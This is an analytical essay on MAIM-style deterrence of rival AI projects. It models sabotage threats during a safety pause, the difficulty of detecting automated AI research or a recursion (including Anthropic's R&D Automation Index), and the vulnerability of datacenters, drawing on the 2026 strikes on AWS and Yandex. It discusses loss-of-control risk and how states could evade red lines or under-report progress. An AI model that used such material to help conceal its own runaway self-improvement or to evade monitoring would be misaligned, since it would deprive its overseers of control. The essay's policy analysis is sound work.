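This could greatly reduce how far a leader falls behind during a safety pause. In the earlier example of a twelve-month pause, a rival that avoided a recursion would finish six months ahead rather than five years.

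Hardening is a more doubtful benefit. Reducing p by 0.2 would be worth 2.6 to the rival when C is 3 and 8 when C is 30, so a rival facing heavy punishment would be willing to spend a good deal on protection. That spending would slow its research, but it would also weaken the leader's threat. Hardening is also poor evidence of aggression if the leader has just threatened to attack. A rival with no plans for a recursion might want protection because it did not trust the leader to judge its intentions correctly.

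Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a robust response. That is plausible if the response includes severe punishment, but less so if the worst it expects is a ruined training run.

### Three models of the race

Three formal models of the choice between racing and restraint include the dangers of losing the race and losing control of AI, but none gives either state the option of sabotage.

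*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two identical states that each want to deploy AGI before the other. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case the deployer gains its value, V, and the other state gains nothing. If it is unsafe, a disaster follows and each state loses D. The deployer also bears a cost, I, in either case. The deployer's expected payoff is therefore πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other state's is −(1 − π)D.

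The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from a disaster, so D cancels out when a state compares the two roles. A state prefers to deploy once πV exceeds I. If I is 1, π is 0.5 and D is 10, each state will deploy once V passes 2, although the deployer can expect a net loss until V reaches 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". Raising D to 100 moves the upper end of the region to 102, but each state will still deploy once V passes 2.

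A penalty that falls only on the deployer does not cancel out. Tan considers a financial liability of this kind, which would make developers forfeit money for deploying without safety certification. A maiming attack would have a similar effect. If it added an expected loss of 1.5 for the deployer alone, the states in the example would wait until V reached 5. Tan cautions, however, that a state might accept even a large liability in exchange for total dominance, and a state facing sabotage might reason the same way.

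Tan's result assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. But if the leader has truly paused and its rival also holds back, nobody deploys and there is no disaster. The rival should then wait until V reaches 12, because its own restraint now protects it. Tan also argues that a state would again weigh the risk of disaster if monitoring could confirm that its rival could not deploy for a long time. A leader that paused at the edge of a recursion could not offer that assurance, since it might restart within days.

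Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon are more hopeful about restraint in an earlier RAND model. According to Tan, they find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the states in their model are deciding whether to start racing, while the states in his are already in a race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that fear of disaster can restrain states. Their preprint models two players, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, that each choose once whether to race or pause. Pausing only slows a player down, so a player that pauses can still win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If control of the AI is lost, both players lose an amount K. A winner that raced has a 15% chance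 of causing that loss of control, and a winner that paused has none.

If the two players are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give three ranges for K. Below about 1.6, both players race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise. Above 8.9, both pause whatever they expect the other to do. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, so a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

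Of their four worlds, "Subversion" is the closest to a leader's safety pause. The Frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the Laggard races to take advantage. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. By racing while the Frontrunner pauses, the Laggard raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. With the other assumptions unchanged, Subversion occurs when K is between about 1.0 and 3.7.

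If K is 2, racing is worth about 0.18 to the Laggard and pausing is worth 0.10. Suppose successful sabotage would take the Laggard out of the race and leave it with a payoff of 0. The Laggard would then prefer to pause once p, the probability of successful sabotage, exceeded about 0.45, even without any punishment. If K is 1, so that the Laggard is less afraid of a catastrophe, p has to exceed 0.57.

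These thresholds are much lower than 0.77 because the Laggard gains something by holding back. Pausing preserves a one-in-ten chance of a safe win, while sabotage would leave the Laggard with none, so L in the original inequality is −0.1. The RAND objection does not apply to a rival in this position, but it would if the rival thought that holding back meant certain defeat.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are the most optimistic about restraint. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this advantage is what would make a race so dangerous. In their game, each of two states receives 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. (Their table appears to list these last two payoffs in reverse, but their explanation requires this order.) They call the game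 a trust dilemma, because each state wants to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races.

With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will cooperate. A rival that could see the leader had paused would have no reason to race, and the leader would not need to threaten it.

But the lone racer's payoff is only 2 partly because others might attack it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state falling behind might strike its rival's datacenters or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They also count the risks that the state would lose control of the system or that whoever controlled it would end democracy at home. Sabotage therefore affects the payoffs, even though neither player can choose it as a move. If racing alone without interference were worth 12, a state would prefer to race when its opponent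 cooperated, but a threat of sabotage could reverse that preference. If a successful attack reduced the payoff to 0, any p above one in six would make cooperation the better choice.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. But if American sabotage would stop a Chinese project more than half the time, the risk of waiting would fall below 10%, and the United States would be safer holding back. A p of 0.51 would therefore give the leader a reason to pause, even though it would not deter a rival that stood to gain 10 and lose 3.

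## Could a state tell that a rival had crossed the line?

In the examples so far, the leader had an 80% chance of noticing that a rival had crossed the red line. Whether that is realistic depends on what the line forbids, because satellites can detect only some parts of an AI project.

### What is visible from outside

The physical side of a frontier project is hard to hide. Its datacenters hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, give off too much heat to be built underground easily. A foreign government can photograph the buildings, estimate their power supply and try to track chip purchases. But this doesn't show which algorithms or training methods the project uses, and a datacenter designing the next model may look just like one answering customers' questions.

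Public information reveals less about AI systems than it used to. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems.

An intelligence recursion might be even harder to spot than a training run, because it could start on chips the developer already owns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for figures on how much developers spend on running AI systems as researchers, and found none. They quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A change like that could happen without any visible change to the developer's buildings.

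Spies can find out some of what satellites miss. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax", and Delaney expects that China could follow technical work inside American projects. But if the United States is the one that paused, it has to spy on Chinese labs, which is probably harder.

### Two ways to be wrong

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM requires states to observe each other better than they probably can. A state might attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and activate their sabotage plans, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A state might also miss a dangerous project. For example, American spies might never learn that a Chinese lab has adopted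 a powerful new model architecture.

He expects such errors partly because governments watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and datacenters are the easiest signs of progress to follow, but better algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less and needed much less infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

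AI progress may also be too fast and too widely spread for intelligence agencies to follow. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs that develop frontier models, some with several sites. Chinese firms pose the same difficulty and are harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Many of these firms release their models openly, so American analysts can study them, but only after they are built.

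Finally, spying provokes countermeasures. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information to look further behind. It also can't easily tell whether a foreign spy has come to monitor a red line or to steal its research.

The DeepSeek case shows that capability can jump without the build-up that analysts expect. A recursion might be harder to hide, because running thousands of AI systems as researchers around the clock would take a lot of chips. An intelligence agency could therefore probably list the sites where a recursion was possible, but it would struggle to tell whether one was under way.

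Both errors weaken deterrence. Missed crossings lower p, the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader attacks and succeeds. False alarms matter because a rival gains less by holding back if it may be attacked anyway. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader would successfully sabotage it even though it had halted. As before, G is the rival's gain from crossing undisturbed, C its loss from sabotage and L its loss from halting. Halting is now worth −L − q(C − L), and the rival does better to hold back when

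p > (G + L + q(C − L)) / (G + C).

In the earlier example of heavy punishment (G = 10, C = 30, L = 3), a q of 0.2 raises the threshold for p from 0.33 to 0.46.

A leader could try to miss fewer crossings by acting on weaker evidence, but this would also raise q. Suppose, using invented figures, that it attacks after 70% of alarms and that 70% of its attacks succeed. If it insists on strong evidence, it might notice 80% of crossings and misread 5% of harmless projects. Then p is 0.39, which is above the rival's threshold of 0.34, so the rival holds back. If it accepts weak evidence, it might notice 95% of crossings and misread half of the harmless projects. Then p rises to 0.47, but the threshold rises to 0.49, so the rival does better to cross. The second case assumes a very jumpy leader, but a government that thought a single miss would be fatal might well behave that way.

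### What a red line has to do

Better intelligence would help only if the line were well chosen. MIRI sets three conditions for a red line. A state must not be able to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, other states must be able to monitor it, and they must be able to communicate it clearly. MIRI applies these conditions to an example Hendrycks gave on X, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which he expected to take months and to be discernible from outside.

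Communication is the easiest of the three, since "fully automated" is at least a definite phrase. But a rival might get most of what it wanted without full automation. MIRI compares this to salami slicing, in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to justify a response. AI's help to researchers grows smoothly from one model to the next, so there may be no day when a lab starts doing something plainly different. Delaney adds that a state could gradually enlarge its chip stocks and training runs. A lab could also have a person approve each experiment and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

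Monitoring is difficult because the permitted activity is close to the forbidden one. A state may let AI systems write software on their own, and the same systems might soon be able to produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. MIRI objects that a government would be reacting about as late as it could if it waited for a rival to deploy automated researchers.

Moving the line back to the development of models that could run a recursion would give more warning, but MIRI sees three problems with it. AI abilities tend to improve together, so training a model to be excellent at programming would probably also make it better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. And they can improve a model considerably after its main training, through further tuning or by giving it software tools, so a model that tested below the line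 could be above it a few months later.

### Is a recursion already under way?

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, the most detailed public measure so far of how much AI research an AI does. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic had not reached AL5 in any area it measured.

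So Anthropic had not crossed the line as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time, already more than the thousands in their example. The main difference from that example is how much people still direct and check the work. A foreign agency that counted the agents would still not know whether a recursion was under way.

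The index would be a poor trigger for an attack even if a government trusted it. It rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and nothing special happens at 30% or 50%. Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research without reaching AL5, so the 26% figure does not measure how far the company has come toward the line. According to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*, Anthropic did not say how close its systems were to recursive self-improvement.

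A government should not trust the index much, either. Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. That may satisfy the American public, but officials in Beijing would have to trust evaluators who were given access by an American company. A company that publishes its figures freely today would also have a strong reason to understate them, or to stop publishing, if a high number could bring an attack on its datacenters.

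The index describes an American company, so it mainly helps China monitor the United States. If the United States paused, it would need the same figures from its Chinese rivals, which would have the stronger motive to report low ones.

### The missing number

The share of research that AI does is also a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from better AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster.

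They estimate the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, and they estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They have almost no direct evidence on whether it does. As a rough check, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between a Claude model from February 2025 and a recent one, that gain comes to about 9% a point. This is below the threshold, though they think the figure is rising.

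The fourfold gain is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that human labour sped up by a factor of about 1.55, which by the same arithmetic is less than 3% a point. METR, which evaluates AI systems, also warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that staff give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

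Harder data have not settled the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to on average. Kwa (2026) infers from similar figures that AI coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), in August Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Kwa and Anthropic could both be right, because doubling researchers' output doesn't double the speed of research if they don't have enough computing power for experiments.

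The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. If they used that estimate and kept their other assumptions, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. Anthropic would then be above the threshold on the engineers' own estimate, but still well below it on Redwood's guess.

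So specialists with access to published company data can't yet agree whether research at one American lab is twice as fast, let alone whether the gains are speeding up further gains. A foreign intelligence agency might have stolen better data, but it would still have to interpret them. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until it can improve it no further. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. An agency that saw a sudden jump would not know whether it was a spurt or the start of a much larger acceleration.

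This evidence also suggests that full automation may be the wrong place to draw the line. A lab could automate all of its research and still see progress slow because new ideas became harder to find or it ran short of chips. Progress could also speed up greatly while people still supervised the work, and METR faults Anthropic's risk report for overlooking that possibility. A state that attacked every fully automated lab and no others could therefore hit a harmless project and spare a dangerous one, even if it knew exactly which labs were fully automated.

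### Would there be time to respond?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to several of these objections. On speed, they say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. Delaney also thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice, and considers a sudden leap unlikely given the fairly steady trend so far. If the loops are still as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, that somewhat supports the slower view. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise", though experts disagree about how likely the extreme cases are.

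If a recursion took months, rivals would have time to respond, but they could still respond too late to protect a pause. If progress sped up tenfold, a rival that went unnoticed for two months would make as much progress as now takes 20 months, nearly three times the upper estimate of the American lead.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line announced in advance. Laws use deliberately open terms such as "reasonable" and still restrain people, and the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO territory. Nobody has said exactly when a NATO country would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague to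 shape anyone's expectations, and give "AGI" as an example.

This is a good answer to the worry about communication, and a partial answer to salami slicing, because a rival that doesn't know the exact limit has to leave a margin instead of going right up to it. But in all of these examples the authorities can find out what happened. NATO radar shows where the jet is, a blackout is obvious, and a court hears evidence before it decides what was reasonable. A state watching for a recursion may be unsure both where its own line is and what its rival is doing. Ambiguity about the line doesn't help the state find out what its rival is doing, and it may raise q, because a rival that wants to avoid sabotage can't be sure it has done enough.

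Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if all other communication fails, a state can use early escalations to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. Delaney agrees that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But the rival will understand the warning only if it recognises the sabotage and connects it with what it was doing. It might mistake a quietly sabotaged training run for bad luck. Sabotage can deter a rival that doesn't know who is responsible, but a warning about a particular line works only if the rival knows who sent it, so the leader would have to give up some of the secrecy that makes covert sabotage attractive.

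Warnings also take time. If the leader tried three rungs of the escalation ladder and waited a month after each to see whether the rival backed down, the recursion would run for three more months. If the recursion was slow, the leader could accept the delay, and escalating in steps might well be the safest way to find out where each side stood.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they regard this as a feature of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of MAIM against an unregulated race. It is less help to a leader deciding whether to pause, who needs to know that somebody will notice if the rival goes ahead. (How an error could lead to war is a separate matter.)

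### Lines that are easier to see

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja also think states could fall back on earlier lines with wider safety margins if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. The table compares the candidate lines.

| Red line | What outsiders can see | How a rival could get round it | What else it would forbid |
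|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous AI research | Little without spies or inspectors | Keep people nominally in charge | Very little |
| AI leads more than a set share of research | What developers choose to report | Under-report the share | Some ordinary AI-assisted research |
| Models able to run a recursion | Models that developers release | Improve a model after its tests | Many general-purpose models |
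| Large concentrations of chips | Buildings, power and some chip purchases | Disperse the chips or use better algorithms | Large cloud and consumer services |
| Advanced chip fabrication | Factories and their equipment | Use chips it already has | New advanced chips for any purpose |

Lines that are easier for outsiders to see also forbid more. In Arnold's example of the Chinese cloud service, an attack would be a terrible mistake under a ban on recursion. Under a limit on the concentration of chips, the service itself would be a violation, so the attack would no longer rest on an error, but China would still lose a harmless and useful service. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

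A chip limit would also become outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 90,000 chips today would need 30,000 in a year and 10,000 in two, and smaller clusters are easier to hide. But the limit might last longer than that. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which finds that efficiency in the main stage of training has improved by only about 1.5 times a year at small scale, compared with 2.5 times at the frontier. At the slower rate, the same model would still need 60,000 chips after one year and 40,000 after two. Many improvements seem to help only on large clusters, so capping cluster size might also slow some of the progress that would make the cap outdated. For a pause of a year or so, the limit would probably work well enough if states set it with a margin.

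The leader would find such a limit awkward, though. A paused United States would still run large datacenters for its customers, and any limit low enough to restrain Chinese labs would cover many of those datacenters. The United States could ask for an exception for commercial services, but then outsiders would again have to know what the chips were doing.

MIRI objects that using threats of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to enforce a line that it needs inspections to see. Starting with a limit on chip concentrations avoids this problem, since a state can largely monitor that limit by satellite. The leader could threaten to enforce the limit, and offer to relax it for datacenters that admit inspectors. But its first demand would then also be its harshest, because it would be asking a rival to idle datacenters that the rival hadn't misused.

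## How vulnerable are AI datacenters to physical attack?

A leader whose rival had crossed the line and ignored every warning could still try to destroy the datacenters doing the work. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the rival could protect them. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The world's largest supercomputer would also be difficult to cool underground and hard to expand later.

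The paper gives no source for these estimates. When it came out in March 2025, there was hardly any wartime experience to compare them with, but two wars in 2026 provided some.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two datacenters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A strike close to an AWS datacenter in Bahrain damaged it too. These are believed to be the first deliberate airstrikes on datacenters in any conflict (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

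AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of datacenters with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once, more than AWS had planned for. Bahrain lost one zone in March. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that a second failed in April and took the whole region offline.

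That spring AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, but this proved optimistic. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, and that it was still working on the other two. For Bahrain it promised only another update in early 2027. Most customers had moved elsewhere before the Bahrain region failed, according to the Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

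There may have been a later attack. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with missiles on 21 July. The Reuters report mentions only the disruption in March and April, so the claim needs better evidence.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In October Ukraine attacked datacenters belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine and much of its cloud computing, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters. Drones hit sites in Sasovo on 8 October, in Kaluga on 9 October and near Vladimir on 11 October. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* reports that these were three of Yandex's six major datacenters and that Sasovo and Vladimir shut down entirely. Kaluga, Yandex's largest, lost several of its modules. Across Russia, people could not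 order taxis, make payments or check their email.

Besides Yandex's datacenters, Ukraine hit one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, on 14 October and one belonging to the internet company VK on 18 October, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

Yandex recovered much faster than AWS. Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026) reported that some services were already returning on the day of the third strike. By 30 October the key functions of all its services were working again, according to the company's statement in *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026). Yandex also opened a new cloud zone at another location, which Vedomosti says took 13 days. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the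 company as saying that 2.84% of the data in its cloud could not be recovered, because the equipment was badly damaged and the affected customers had kept no backups there.

The Yandex case is the closest so far to an attack on an AI project, because Sasovo and Vladimir housed all three of the company's supercomputers, which it used to train neural networks. Soon after the strikes, UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reported that all three might be out of service, and one specialist expected repairs to be extremely difficult because the chips were scarce. But later in October, Yandex announced that the machines were undamaged and that it was already setting them up at new sites. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) notes that the company gave no date for restarting them. If Yandex's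 account is accurate, Ukraine interrupted the use of the supercomputers but didn't destroy them.

### Why did one company recover faster?

Amazon had reasons to wait, because Iran might have attacked again during repairs, replacement chips were scarce, and customers could use AWS datacenters in other countries. Yandex, by contrast, had to get its services running inside Russia, and the Russian digital ministry helped it find backup sites. A government that regarded superintelligence as essential to its survival would probably treat its frontier project as at least that urgent. The AWS case is therefore good evidence that an attacker can disable a building for six months or more, but weaker evidence that the work done there would stop for as long.

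Preparation made even more difference in Kyiv. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a datacenter of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that only about one client in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An AI developer could also reserve computers elsewhere, or at least store copies of its model weights and training data there, so that an attack would delay it without destroying its past work. If the reserve computers were abroad, the attacker would have to either spare them or bomb a third country.

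None of these attacks tested what MAIM requires. Each attacker was already at war with its target or the target's allies, whereas a leader protecting a safety pause would be striking first, in peacetime, and would have to expect retaliation. Most of the disrupted work was ordinary cloud computing. The Yandex sites were in a nuclear-armed country, but Russia isn't close to leading in AI. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

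Both attackers were also fairly close to their targets. The United States and China are an ocean apart, and neither could reach datacenters deep inside the other with only drones like those that hit Yandex. But slow drones got through to several sites in a country that had been at war for more than four years, which makes Hendrycks and colleagues' claim about much faster missiles easier to believe.

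### One site and a whole programme

According to Martin, datacenters are vulnerable because they are large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on one another, so damage to one part can stop the rest. These features make a single site easier to disable, but they are weaker evidence that an attack could disable a national AI programme, which may have many sites.

A frontier site can be far larger than any datacenter Ukraine has hit. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the Kaluga site a power capacity of 63 megawatts. The first phase of Stargate UAE, an AI datacenter that American companies are helping to build in Abu Dhabi, is designed for 1 gigawatt, about 16 times as much. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the original plan for the surrounding campus at 5 gigawatts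 spread over ten square miles. A strike large enough to disable the Kaluga site might leave most of such a campus running. But a state that put its whole frontier project on one campus would still give its rivals a single target.

Yandex is an example of how the damage grows with the number of sites lost. Meduza reports that the company used to hold drills in which it shut down one of its six datacenters and moved the load to the others. According to UA.News, a source familiar with Yandex's systems told The Bell that losing one site need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three could endanger core services. The first strike on a well-prepared programme may therefore achieve little, because other sites have the spare capacity to take over the work.

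### If a fifth of the computing power is destroyed

In the earlier example of a twelve-month pause, an unopposed rival reaches the line halfway through and finishes six months ahead. Suppose instead that the leader destroys 20% of the rival's AI computing power on the day the rival crosses the line, and that research slows in proportion to the computing power lost.

If the loss falls evenly on everything the rival does, its research continues at 80% of its former speed. In the remaining six months it makes 4.8 months of progress, so the attack delays it by 1.2 months. If it replaces the lost capacity after three months, the delay is 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

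But if the destroyed 20% contained the entire frontier project, all frontier research stops until the rival can restart it elsewhere. The table compares these cases.

| What the attack does to the rival | Delay in months | Rival's lead when the pause ends, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Slows all research by 20%, with repairs after three months | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Slows all research by 20%, with no repairs | 1.2 | 4.8 |
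| Stops the frontier project, which restarts elsewhere after one month | 1 | 5 |
| Stops the frontier project, which restarts elsewhere after three months | 3 | 3 |
| Stops the frontier project for the rest of the pause | 6 | 0 |

So the same amount of destruction could delay the rival by anywhere from a few weeks to half a year. Knowing which datacenter housed the frontier project would help the leader a great deal, but outsiders find this hard to determine. Even the lower estimates of the delay may be too high, because a laboratory that lost a fifth of its chips would drop its least promising experiments first.

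A 20% slowdown would be a poor defence against a rival that is using AI to speed up its own AI research. If that research ran at ten times the normal pace, the rival would still make four years' worth of progress in six months, instead of five years' worth.

### How much would the leader have to destroy?

The rival can protect its research by taking computing power from other uses. Suppose it uses 40% of its AI computing power for frontier research and 60% to serve customers. If it lost 20% of the total, it could keep research at full strength by cutting customer services from 60% to 40%. The leader would have to destroy more than 60% of the total to slow research at all, and 80% to halve its speed.

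Yandex already moves computing capacity between serving users and training every day. Valery Stromov, who runs its Alice assistant, said in an interview quoted by CNews that an automatic system switches some servers to training in the evening, when fewer people are using the service.

A large training run can't move to just any datacenter, though, because it needs many closely connected chips. Mint, in its summary of Martin's analysis, notes that small sites spread around a country cannot replace the clusters that train advanced models. A recursion might be easier to move, because much of the work would be running thousands of copies of an AI researcher, which is similar to running copies of a model for customers. The rival would still need big clusters to train each new generation of AI, so an attack on its largest sites might slow the recursion at that stage even if the AI researchers kept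 working.

The number of sites also affects whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the rival has ten equal datacenters, so that the leader has to disable eight of them to halve its research. If each strike independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With the earlier 80% chances that the leader notices the crossing and then decides to attack, p comes to about 0.28. That is too low to deter the rival, since p had to exceed 0.77 in the original example and 0.33 even when the leader threatens heavy punishment. The 80% chance of deciding to attack is also generous, because hitting eight datacenters at once is at the top of the escalation ladder.

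If the rival kept its frontier project in one datacenter and could not move it, a single strike with a 90% chance of success would give a p of 0.58. That would be enough to deter the rival if the leader also threatened heavy punishment, but not enough in the original example. Physical attack is therefore most useful against a project concentrated in one place, and the rival can choose whether to concentrate its project.

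### Replacing the chips

How long destroying a datacenter delays its owner depends largely on how soon the owner can get new chips. Hendrycks and colleagues note that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If a rival's computing power were also doubling every year and an attack destroyed a fifth of it, the rival would be back to its old level in a little over three months, provided its chip deliveries continued as planned. A year after the attack, it would still have 10% less computing power than it had planned.

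Replacing destroyed datacenters would be expensive, but the cost would probably not be decisive. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt should cost $30 billion. At that price, a state that lost 2 of its 10 gigawatts of AI capacity would need $60 billion to replace them. Time could be a bigger constraint than money. Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and only the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. A rival that had to build from scratch would probably not finish within a year-long pause, but one with empty buildings and power connections could begin restoring capacity as soon as the chips arrived.

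Export controls would make a strike more damaging. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Martin expects Russia to have trouble replacing. China also has fewer chips than the United States, so losing a given number would hurt it more. This would help the United States if it were ahead and trying to hold China back. But China would also have a stronger reason to store spare chips away from its datacenters, which would make them much harder for a foreign government to find.

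### Air defence

Most datacenter security, such as fences, cameras and controlled entrances, is designed to keep out intruders on the ground and does not stop drones. Stokel-Walker reports that owners can install protective screens and systems that detect approaching aircraft, but that aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down drones without official permission. Air defence is therefore mostly the government's job. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by Kahn, said that building more datacenters in the Middle East might require "missile defense on data centers".

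UAE officials seem to be considering interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete to protect datacenters, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Interceptors might stop many drones like those that hit Amazon and Yandex. The attacks of 2026 don't show whether any defence could protect a datacenter from hypersonic missiles. Even partial protection would matter, because the leader would need a larger attack to be confident of success, and a larger attack is harder to keep limited.

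Chips are easier to defend when they are concentrated at one site. A state can surround one campus with its best air defences, but if it spreads the same chips over ten sites, it has to spread the defences too.

### Building underground

Building underground is the most thorough way to harden a datacenter, and it is more feasible than Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of several hundred billion dollars makes it seem. At Stargate UAE's price, 5 gigawatts would cost $150 billion above ground, so an underground version would cost a few times as much. A great power might well pay that if it thought its survival was at stake.

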